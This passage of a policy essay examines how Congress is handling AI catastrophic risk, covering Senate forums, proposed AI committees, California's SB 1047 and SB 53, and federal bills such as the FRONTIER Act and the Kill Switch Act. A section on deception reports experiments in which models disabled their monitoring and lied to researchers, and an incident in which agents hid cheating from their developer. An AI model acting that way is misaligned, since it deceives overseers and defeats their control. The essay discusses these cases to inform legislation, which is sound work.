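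Chuck Schumer announced his 2023 Senate briefings, the "insight forums", as a supplement to ordinary hearings (APS News, *Congress Scrambles to Steer AI Development*, 2023). The first, in September, brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates together with labour and civil rights leaders. Senators in the audience had to submit their questions in writing, and Elizabeth Warren complained about this and about the exclusion of the press. Schumer asked everyone at the table whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. The result made headlines but gave no guidance for drafting a bill, since people who favour a licensing agency and people who favour a research grant could both say yes.

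Schumer ran the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds. The forums were unusually broad, and the eighth took up doomsday scenarios directly. But the resulting road map did not propose specific legislation, as The Washington Times (2024) observed. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) reports that the group backed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. On most other matters, the Senate AI Working Group addressed the committees and wrote that it hoped they would "continue to seek outside input". The committees could have been doing that since the spring of 2023, but some may have waited for Schumer's group to finish, which is a risk whenever leaders create a special process alongside the regular one.

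Bernie Sanders's briefing on 16 September 2026 was much smaller. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describes the plan for a private one-hour session, open to senators of both parties, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Hinton was the best-known speaker. Cotra had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, so senators could hear about it from an investigator. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement.

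Nobody on that list was likely to argue that the warnings were exaggerated. Sanders's letter of invitation described the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", and he already had legislation to pause AI development. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). LaCasse had reported before the briefing that Sanders was planning the bill, so the plan predated it.

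After speaking at the closed briefing, Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He may be right about the lawmakers, but as a speaker he wasn't a neutral observer. Because the briefing was closed, outsiders can't tell whether any senator pressed him on what such an agency would test for.

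Small changes would have made the session easier to trust. Sanders could have given a third of the hour to Sayash Kapoor, who thinks known security methods would have prevented the July attack, and asked Cotra to respond. He could also have published the speakers' written material afterwards while keeping senators' questions private.

### Roundtables and task forces

A roundtable is much less formal than a hearing, which suits members who are still forming their views. But the conversation can wander, as it did when a House Oversight subcommittee met executives and academics on 16 April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news article that Min's staff reposted, lists the members' concerns. One worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another about AI that refuses on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal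 force. Others raised fake pornography, the war with Iran and the climate. Eric Burlison, the Republican who opened the meeting, wanted to know how a congressional district could attract AI firms.

Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund safety research, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

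The June 2025 hearing lacked this disagreement. Atkinson's two statements also raise the question of how he can be confident about the outcome if so little is known about the models. Perhaps somebody asked him, but the article doesn't mention it. Beall, who was also on this panel, warned that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns. Crane's question would have been a good moment to ask Beall about the race he had said nobody could win.

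A task force can study a subject for longer than a hearing or briefing allows. In February 2024 the House's Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and its Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party to a task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. Its report that December contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and favoured gradual steps through existing agencies. The task force could not mark up a bill, and it expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

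The task force looks like a failure if judged by bill text, but several of its members are now central to Congress's work on AI. Obernolte is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu is a sponsor of a bill requiring a "kill switch". Bill Foster, who wants a House select committee, and Don Beyer, a co-chair of the new caucus, also served. Party leaders presumably picked people who were already interested, so the task force is not the only reason for their prominence. Still, ten months of shared study with members of the other party seems better preparation for writing a law than a single afternoon session with Elon Musk.

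### What experiments on deliberation have found

Researchers have tested structured discussion mostly on ordinary citizens. The best-known American experiment is "America in One Room", which James Fishkin and colleagues analysed in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021. In September 2019 they brought more than 500 registered voters, recruited to represent the country, to Dallas for a long weekend. The participants read balanced briefing materials on five contested issues, including immigration and health care, and discussed the issues in moderated small groups. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of competing experts. A control group stayed at home and answered the same surveys.

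The parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, and some of the changes were very large for a single weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants' feelings towards the other party also warmed by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale.

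Discussion alone can make like-minded groups more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) put about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into small groups, each drawn from one city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions without balanced materials or experts. Members of the liberal groups became more liberal, those of the conservative groups more conservative, and opinions within each group grew more alike.

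The political one-sidedness of the Colorado groups may be only part of the explanation, because the rules and information a group is given also seem to matter. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) ran an experiment in Finland on immigration in which some groups contained only like-minded people, and gave every group information, a facilitator and rules for discussion. People who began with negative views of immigration became more tolerant, even in the like-minded groups.

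It is unclear how far these findings would carry over to Congress. Fishkin's participants answered a confidential survey, whereas senators vote in public and have party leaders who may want to keep an issue alive for the next election. Senators have also often taken a position before the discussion starts, and changing it can lose them a primary. AI risk was not among the five issues discussed. The experiment mainly shows that discussion can narrow an existing partisan gap, but the first problem with AI risk is that many members know little about it. Adam Zelizer's experiment, in which briefings led state legislators to cosponsor a bill, is closer to the situation in Congress, but he tested the effect of information, not of argument between members.

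I would therefore borrow the procedures without expecting the same effect sizes. Before a hearing, staff from both parties could agree on a short factual summary and list the facts still in dispute. Members could also choose three questions that every witness must answer, and let the last members to speak follow up on whatever earlier members had no time for. None of this needs a change in the law, and a chair could try it at the next hearing.

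### A caucus, a select committee or a joint committee

After the July break-in and Coxon's resignation, members proposed several permanent or semi-permanent bodies. They differ mainly in their powers.

| Body | Main proponents | Can it compel witnesses? | Can it send a bill to the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House caucus | George Whitesides and Don Beyer (Democrats), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | No | No |
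| House select committee | Bill Foster and Ted Lieu (Democrats) | Yes, under the plan | Only if the House grants the power |
| Senate select committee | Ruben Gallego, Ben Ray Luján and John Hickenlooper (Democrats) | If the Senate grants the power | If the Senate grants the power |
| Joint committee | Chris Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin (Democrats) | If both chambers grant the power | Yes, in Slotkin's version |
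| Commission with outside members | Zoë Baird | If Congress grants the power | No |

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is the only one of its kind. Its founders announced it on 19 November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Because a caucus is a voluntary group, it can start work without permission, but no one is required to listen to it.

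Whitesides wants the caucus to refine and endorse bills, and to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief members soon after a serious incident. These briefings could be very useful. After the July attack, legislators sent separate letters and waited weeks for answers. A caucus could have brought OpenAI, METR and a sceptical security expert together within days. The companies could refuse to attend, but they would have to refuse members of both parties.

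A select committee has staff and usually subpoena power. LaCasse relays a report that Jeffries is open to creating one in the House, and that the main difficulty may be Democrats who sit on committees that already oversee AI. These Democrats have a personal interest, but they also have a reasonable case, because the existing committees know how banks, hospitals and the armed forces work, and a new panel would spend months hiring people while everyone else waited for its report. A spokesperson for Schumer gave essentially the same answer in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), saying that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs.

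Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the post of majority leader, wants a joint committee on AI because the subject concerns every standing committee in the Senate. The joint committee would develop bipartisan bills while the existing committees continued their oversight. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of experts who advised Congress until it ended their funding in 1995. This idea deserves more attention, because a permanent technical staff would help whichever committee ended up in charge.

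Luján made his own call for a select committee on 29 September, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Little in these proposals guarantees that a new committee would examine loss of control. The Office of Sen. Gallego lists national security, workers, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy among the subjects for his committee. A committee that examined each of these properly could easily run out of time in a two-year Congress before it considered rogue agents.

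*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has a much narrower target, the automation of AI research. A committee with this narrower target is easier to judge afterwards, because observers can check whether it produced a bill on that subject.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan commission that would include people from outside government. Her precedents are the commission that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second is encouraging because Congress passed a major intelligence reform five months after the commission reported in July 2004. But the commission took about 20 months to report, and AI developers release new models every few months.

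Baird also writes that when an industry warns about its own products, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over." If the commissioners started from that position, they would have no reason to invite anyone who thinks the companies are wrong about the danger, and they could agree quickly without testing their conclusions against dissent.

### The atomic energy precedent

Slotkin (2026) wrote on 7 December that Congress should set up a joint committee on AI with "full power to pass laws", as it did for nuclear energy in the 1940s. No committee can pass a law by itself, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do.

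Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of each nine from the same party. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members and staff stayed for years and became experts. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

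The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could examine a danger seriously. In 1957 one of its subcommittees held long public hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, at which government scientists and outside critics disagreed about how harmful low doses of radiation are. The committee did much of its work in secret, so these hearings were a substantial public service. By the signs above, they would score well on facts and dissent.

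Over time, though, the committee came to champion the technology it oversaw. Its members pressed for the hydrogen bomb and nuclear power, and in 1957 they steered through a law that capped the industry's liability for accidents. Several influential members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided the work among ordinary committees.

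The nuclear precedent is less attractive for AI. The government owned nearly all nuclear technology in 1946 and could order its own agency to report. Private companies own frontier AI, so a committee would need subpoenas or a disclosure law to learn as much. AI also affects far more of the economy, which gives more existing committees a reason to resist a dedicated one. Members would be at least as tempted to champion AI, because districts that want data centres would press them to. A fixed end date would help, as would a rule letting members from both sides call their own witnesses.

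The atomic committee's limit on each party's seats is worth copying too. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating in late November how to regulate AI quickly. Senator Hickenlooper, who proposed the committee, had asked both candidates for majority leader for a plan in a letter of 19 November (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He gives sound reasons for a select committee, including the speed of the technology and the need for resources, but he also writes that it would draw more attention to the subject while "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust".

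Hickenlooper's sentence gives Republicans a reason to stay away, although he was writing to colleagues during a leadership race and politicians are entitled to want credit for good work. A committee without willing Republicans would struggle to find the 60 votes its bills would need in the Senate. Democrats could reassure Republicans by giving them half the seats, as the House did in 2024, and a say in the first list of witnesses.

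## Turning the warning into a bill

Someone eventually has to turn the warning into a bill that states who must do what, and what happens if they don't. Legislators often stop short of this. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) sorted 3,124 state bills on AI by what they would do and found that one in four was purely procedural, creating a task force, study or report but no substantive policy.

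The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, shows how a fear becomes a definition. The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

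- given help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers both misuse and loss of control. It doesn't mention extinction, and doesn't need to, since anything that threatened humanity would pass the 50-person threshold early on. But the words "single incident" exclude many other harms, such as job losses or ten thousand small frauds committed with a model's help. That probably makes the bill easier to support for Republicans who don't want a general AI regulator, and less attractive to Democrats whose constituents worry most about those harms.

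### California's two attempts

Much of this wording comes from California, where legislators tried twice to write the same warning into law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The legislature passed the first, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Yann LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did Google, Meta, OpenAI and several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

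Governor Gavin Newsom, another Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He then asked Li, the former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Chayes to lead an expert group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so critics could not easily accuse Newsom of picking the panel to revive it.

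The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and did not endorse any bill. The experts recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside researchers get legal protection when they test models. They pointed to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public. Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 that September, exactly a year after the veto.

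| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and large modified versions of them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
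| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
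| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on these risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No requirement |

The order of events suggests that the differences in the table come partly from the experts, who mostly explain what the law contains, and partly from the veto, which explains what it leaves out. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Because of the veto, it already left out the shutdown rule and the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. After the experts' final report, Wiener added the safety frameworks, the transparency reports and the incident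 reports. He also added outside audits starting in 2030, which the report's support for independent checks would have justified, but these were removed before the final vote.

SB 53 doesn't address Newsom's main complaint either. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds a revenue test, which focuses the law even more on the biggest companies. Presumably a misplaced threshold matters less when the duty it triggers is to publish a document. If so, an opponent's stated reason for rejecting a bill may be a poor guide to what would win them over, and a sponsor should ask which duties the opponent would accept.

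Wiener gave up a lot on penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But the larger penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 lets California fine a large developer just for not publishing its framework.

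New York and Illinois have also enacted laws like the weaker bill, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026), so the idea that California dropped became law elsewhere within about a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Newsom himself has shifted, signing an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. That month, US senators were also negotiating a bill that would revive SB 1047's central idea, with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models,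 according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Five proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a bargain between Obernolte and Trahan. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, until Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes their first draft, the Great American AI Act, which dates from June and also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covered only frontier models.

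Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service carried the announcement). The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. They have since released a discussion draft, a text for comment that nobody has formally introduced.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Power to stop a model | State law | Latest status |
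|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Submit the most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing | No release for a developer that doesn't take part | No change announced | Introduced September 2025; sponsors asked leaders for a vote in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model; report incidents and preserve the evidence | Homeland Security can order anything from throttling to a full shutdown | No change announced | Introduced July 2026 |
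| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and two other Republicans, Trahan and two other Democrats | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on the same subjects | In House committee; Trahan summarised a revision on 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | "Targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Federal floor: states may go further | Discussion draft released 2 December |
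| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI until rules exist; federal approval afterwards | A new Department of AI must approve each advanced system | No change announced | Unveiled 23 September |

The sponsors of the first three bills and the ban chose four different departments, one of which doesn't exist. The choice matters to an aide because it helps determine which committees claim the bill.

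### Which companies to cover

Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. If the developer is a company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million, it must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. Once its spending reaches $10 billion and its revenue exceeds $5 billion, it must also hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, puts roughly five companies in that top tier.

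Such high thresholds help win Republican support. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, praised it for recognising that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. High thresholds also weaken the charge of regulatory capture, but they lose the support of anyone who shares Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models.

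Revenue is an odd test of danger. An earlier post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, pointed out that the June draft would have exempted a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, from the main duties. The July bill's spending test is meant to fix this, and the later post welcomes it. But the main duties apply only to companies that meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still owe no safety framework and no audit. The Kill Switch Act has the same gap, because it generally applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the systems it covers. Replacing "and" with "or" between the two tests would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act, but it would also cover firms with large sales and modest AI spending, so it would be better to drop the revenue test.

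The bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The July text also has a smaller problem that a company's lawyers would spot quickly. For the computing threshold, it refers readers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, which are numbered and have no subsections. Somebody evidently renumbered the list without updating the references.

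### What companies must report

Reporting has the broadest appeal of any duty, because people who disagree about the danger can still want to know more. The Republican Erin Houchin, another FRONTIER Act sponsor, said the Hugging Face break-in was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement Rep. Lori Trahan's office published with the bill. Moran, also a Republican, has his own bill on incidents. PYMNTS reports that it would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, and give the department 48 hours to pass the most serious ones to Congress.

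The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, or alters or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk.

In California, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill has no such condition, which is an improvement if the purpose is early warning.

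The bill doesn't define "loss of control". Under Bengio and colleagues' narrow definition, OpenAI would not have had to report the July break-in as a loss of control, but the UN panel's broader definition could include it. If a company can choose between them after an embarrassing incident, it will prefer the one that lets it avoid reporting, so Congress should choose the definition beforehand.

The June draft protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations. The July bill omits this protection, which makes companies' reports less reliable. If a company decides that an incident isn't reportable, an employee may be the only person who can tell the government otherwise. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that whistleblowers have no channel for reporting a breach.

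### Who tests the models

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers above a computing threshold to enter a testing programme at the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department is a plausible choice because it runs the national laboratories and knows a lot about nuclear weapons. But requiring developers to take part doesn't by itself require their models to pass, so a committee should ask what happens to a model that does badly.

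Obernolte and Trahan use private verifiers instead. The developer hires the verifier, and the Commerce Department licenses it after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. The verifier can demand unredacted records at any time. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This partly answers the worry that an evaluator will go easy on the company that pays it, since leniency could put it out of business.

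Private verifiers probably suit Republicans who dislike large new agencies, though Hawley clearly doesn't share that dislike. Safety advocates care more about who writes the standard. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits.

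The FRONTIER Act's standard is hard to apply. A verifier must judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million, which the benefits of almost any successful product would exceed. If the 1% is instead a chance of human extinction, the expected loss is 1% of about eight billion people, or 80 million lives, which no product could justify. Two verifiers who agreed about everything a model had done in testing could therefore reach opposite verdicts, depending on whether they shared Hinton's estimate of the risk or Clément Delangue's near-zero one. The bill has the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for these assessments, so the department would have to deal with this disagreement,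 with far less publicity than Congress attracts.

### Who can stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the steps.

1. A verifier that finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.
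2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

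The government could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days before it had to make its case again. Obernolte's party gets due process and puts the burden of proof on the government, while Trahan's gets an official who can act without first persuading a judge, which Anthropic's leaked draft would have required. The word "imminent" is the weak point, because a developer might spend a year training a model that gets steadily better at evading its controls without posing an imminent catastrophe on any particular day.

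The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports Lieu as saying that the Commerce Department had already used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a company could argue that it barred the department from doing this again.

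Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act is simpler to explain, which is a political advantage. The Department of Homeland Security would order developers to respond in proportion to the threat, from throttling a model to shutting it down, and developers would have to build the controls beforehand. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network defended the bill by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". But a developer can only shut down the copies of a model that it runs itself. If it has published the model's weights, or a thief has copied them, the model will keep running on other people's computers.

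None of these powers would necessarily have prevented the July break-in. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wanted to add language on containing models. LeCun should find this amendment the easiest to support, because it would require the precautions he says were missing.

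### What a violation costs

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day. A company just inside the top tier has about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so a year-long violation could cost it a fifth of that. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or $900 million over the life of a final order, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Lieu and Moran doubled both daily figures.

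Large fines are less divisive than one might expect, given that a Republican is the lead sponsor or a co-author of both bills. Prison sentences are more divisive. Sanders and Casar would allow up to 20 years in some cases, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The threat of prison might deter an executive who would treat a fine as a business expense, but it also makes any vague wording in the bill more consequential.

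### How deception became a reportable incident

The warning that models may deceive their developers began with laboratory experiments. In December 2024 Apollo Research published experiments in which it gave leading models a goal and an opportunity to cheat. Some tried to disable the system monitoring them and lied when the researchers asked about it. Sceptics replied that the researchers had set up the situation to produce this result. The researchers had done so deliberately, to test whether models would deceive them when given the opportunity.

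Nine months later, the warning was part of California law. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior" (the federal bill's wording) and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first condition excludes the experiments that made people worry. This is sensible, because a company that had to file a report whenever a deception test succeeded might run fewer such tests. The second condition excludes trivial cases, such as a chatbot that claims to have checked a file it never opened.

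Obernolte and Trahan copied the clause almost word for word into the July bill. The clause was in the FRONTIER Act four months before Trahan's revision, so it wasn't a response to the Hugging Face attack, which became public only that week. But the attack is a good test of it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the agents told one another that they were breaking their instructions while they were hiding their cheating. That sounds like deceiving the developer. The exception for deception tests probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking at the time.

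The last condition, that catastrophic risk has increased, would be the disputed one. The developer is the first to judge whether its own model meets it, and a company lawyer could cite LeCun's view of the episode to conclude that the risk had not increased. Moran's separate bill covers attempts to evade human oversight. That is a better trigger, because a company can establish that an attempt took place without settling what it means. An amendment to the revised FRONTIER Act could borrow that wording and leave the under secretary to assess the risk.

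A company can't report deception it hasn't noticed, so the clause depends on developers monitoring their models closely and on verifiers having access to the logs. Even so, several years of mandatory reports would test Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that misbehaviour will come to light early.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Apollo's experiments found that capacity in models that were already on sale in 2024, so the bill could outlaw ordinary chatbots unless its definition is very tight.

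### Narrow rules or a ban

The practical argument for a narrow bill is that it can attract both parties, which the Senate's 60-vote rule usually makes necessary. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several bipartisan AI efforts that gained strength after the September resignations, all of them far short of a ban. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, could support the SAFE AI Act without having to agree with Jacobs about extinction. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she cites the bill's "clear rules", its outside check on companies and the room it leaves for her state's own safeguards.

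A better argument than the vote count is that narrow rules make sense across nearly the whole range of expert opinion. If LeCun is right, incident reports and audits will expose sloppy engineering at a modest cost. If Hinton is right, they will give the government evidence, trained staff and a list of the companies involved before it needs them. Congress can also tighten an existing law, much as Illinois built on California's. In June, one safety group thought Obernolte and Trahan's draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By late July, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had called the revised bill the strongest safety proposal to date, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

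Supporters of a ban reply that this approach assumes there will be time to learn from failures. They argue that reporting rules work for plane crashes because people are still alive to learn from them. If a superintelligent system escaped control for good, neither a notice within seven days nor a fine of $10 million a day would help. On this view, the only safe time to act is before such a system exists, when nobody can yet prove that it would be dangerous. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

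A ban would also address the race between companies that Jacob Coxon described. Under an audit, each company would still fear being overtaken if it slowed down, whereas a ban would stop every American company at once. It wouldn't stop Chinese companies, and Casar acknowledges that some people object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement.

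The case is strong for anyone who takes a 10 or 20% chance of extinction seriously, and the usual reply that a ban is unrealistic doesn't answer it. The more serious objections are to the bill's text. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already outperforms most people at many mental tasks, so a court would need to know how much better a system must be to meet the definition. There is also no agreed test for whether a system could disempower humanity. People who think the danger is remote will add that the ban is permanent and would forgo any medical advances such a system might have made. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised Sanders and Casar but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

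Campaigners can support both a narrow bill and a prohibition, as ControlAI does with the Kill Switch Act. They have to choose only when a narrow bill makes a stronger one harder to pass or replaces existing rules. A supporter of a ban could vote for the SAFE AI Act and give up little, because states would remain free to go further. They would give up more under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, because states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and the emergency order would become the only federal power of its kind.

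## Getting a bill to a vote

The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party and has been in a House committee since July. Committee chairs and floor leaders seldom give time to a bill whose supporters are still arguing about what it should contain. Dozens of members called for AI safeguards in September 2026, but they wanted different ones.

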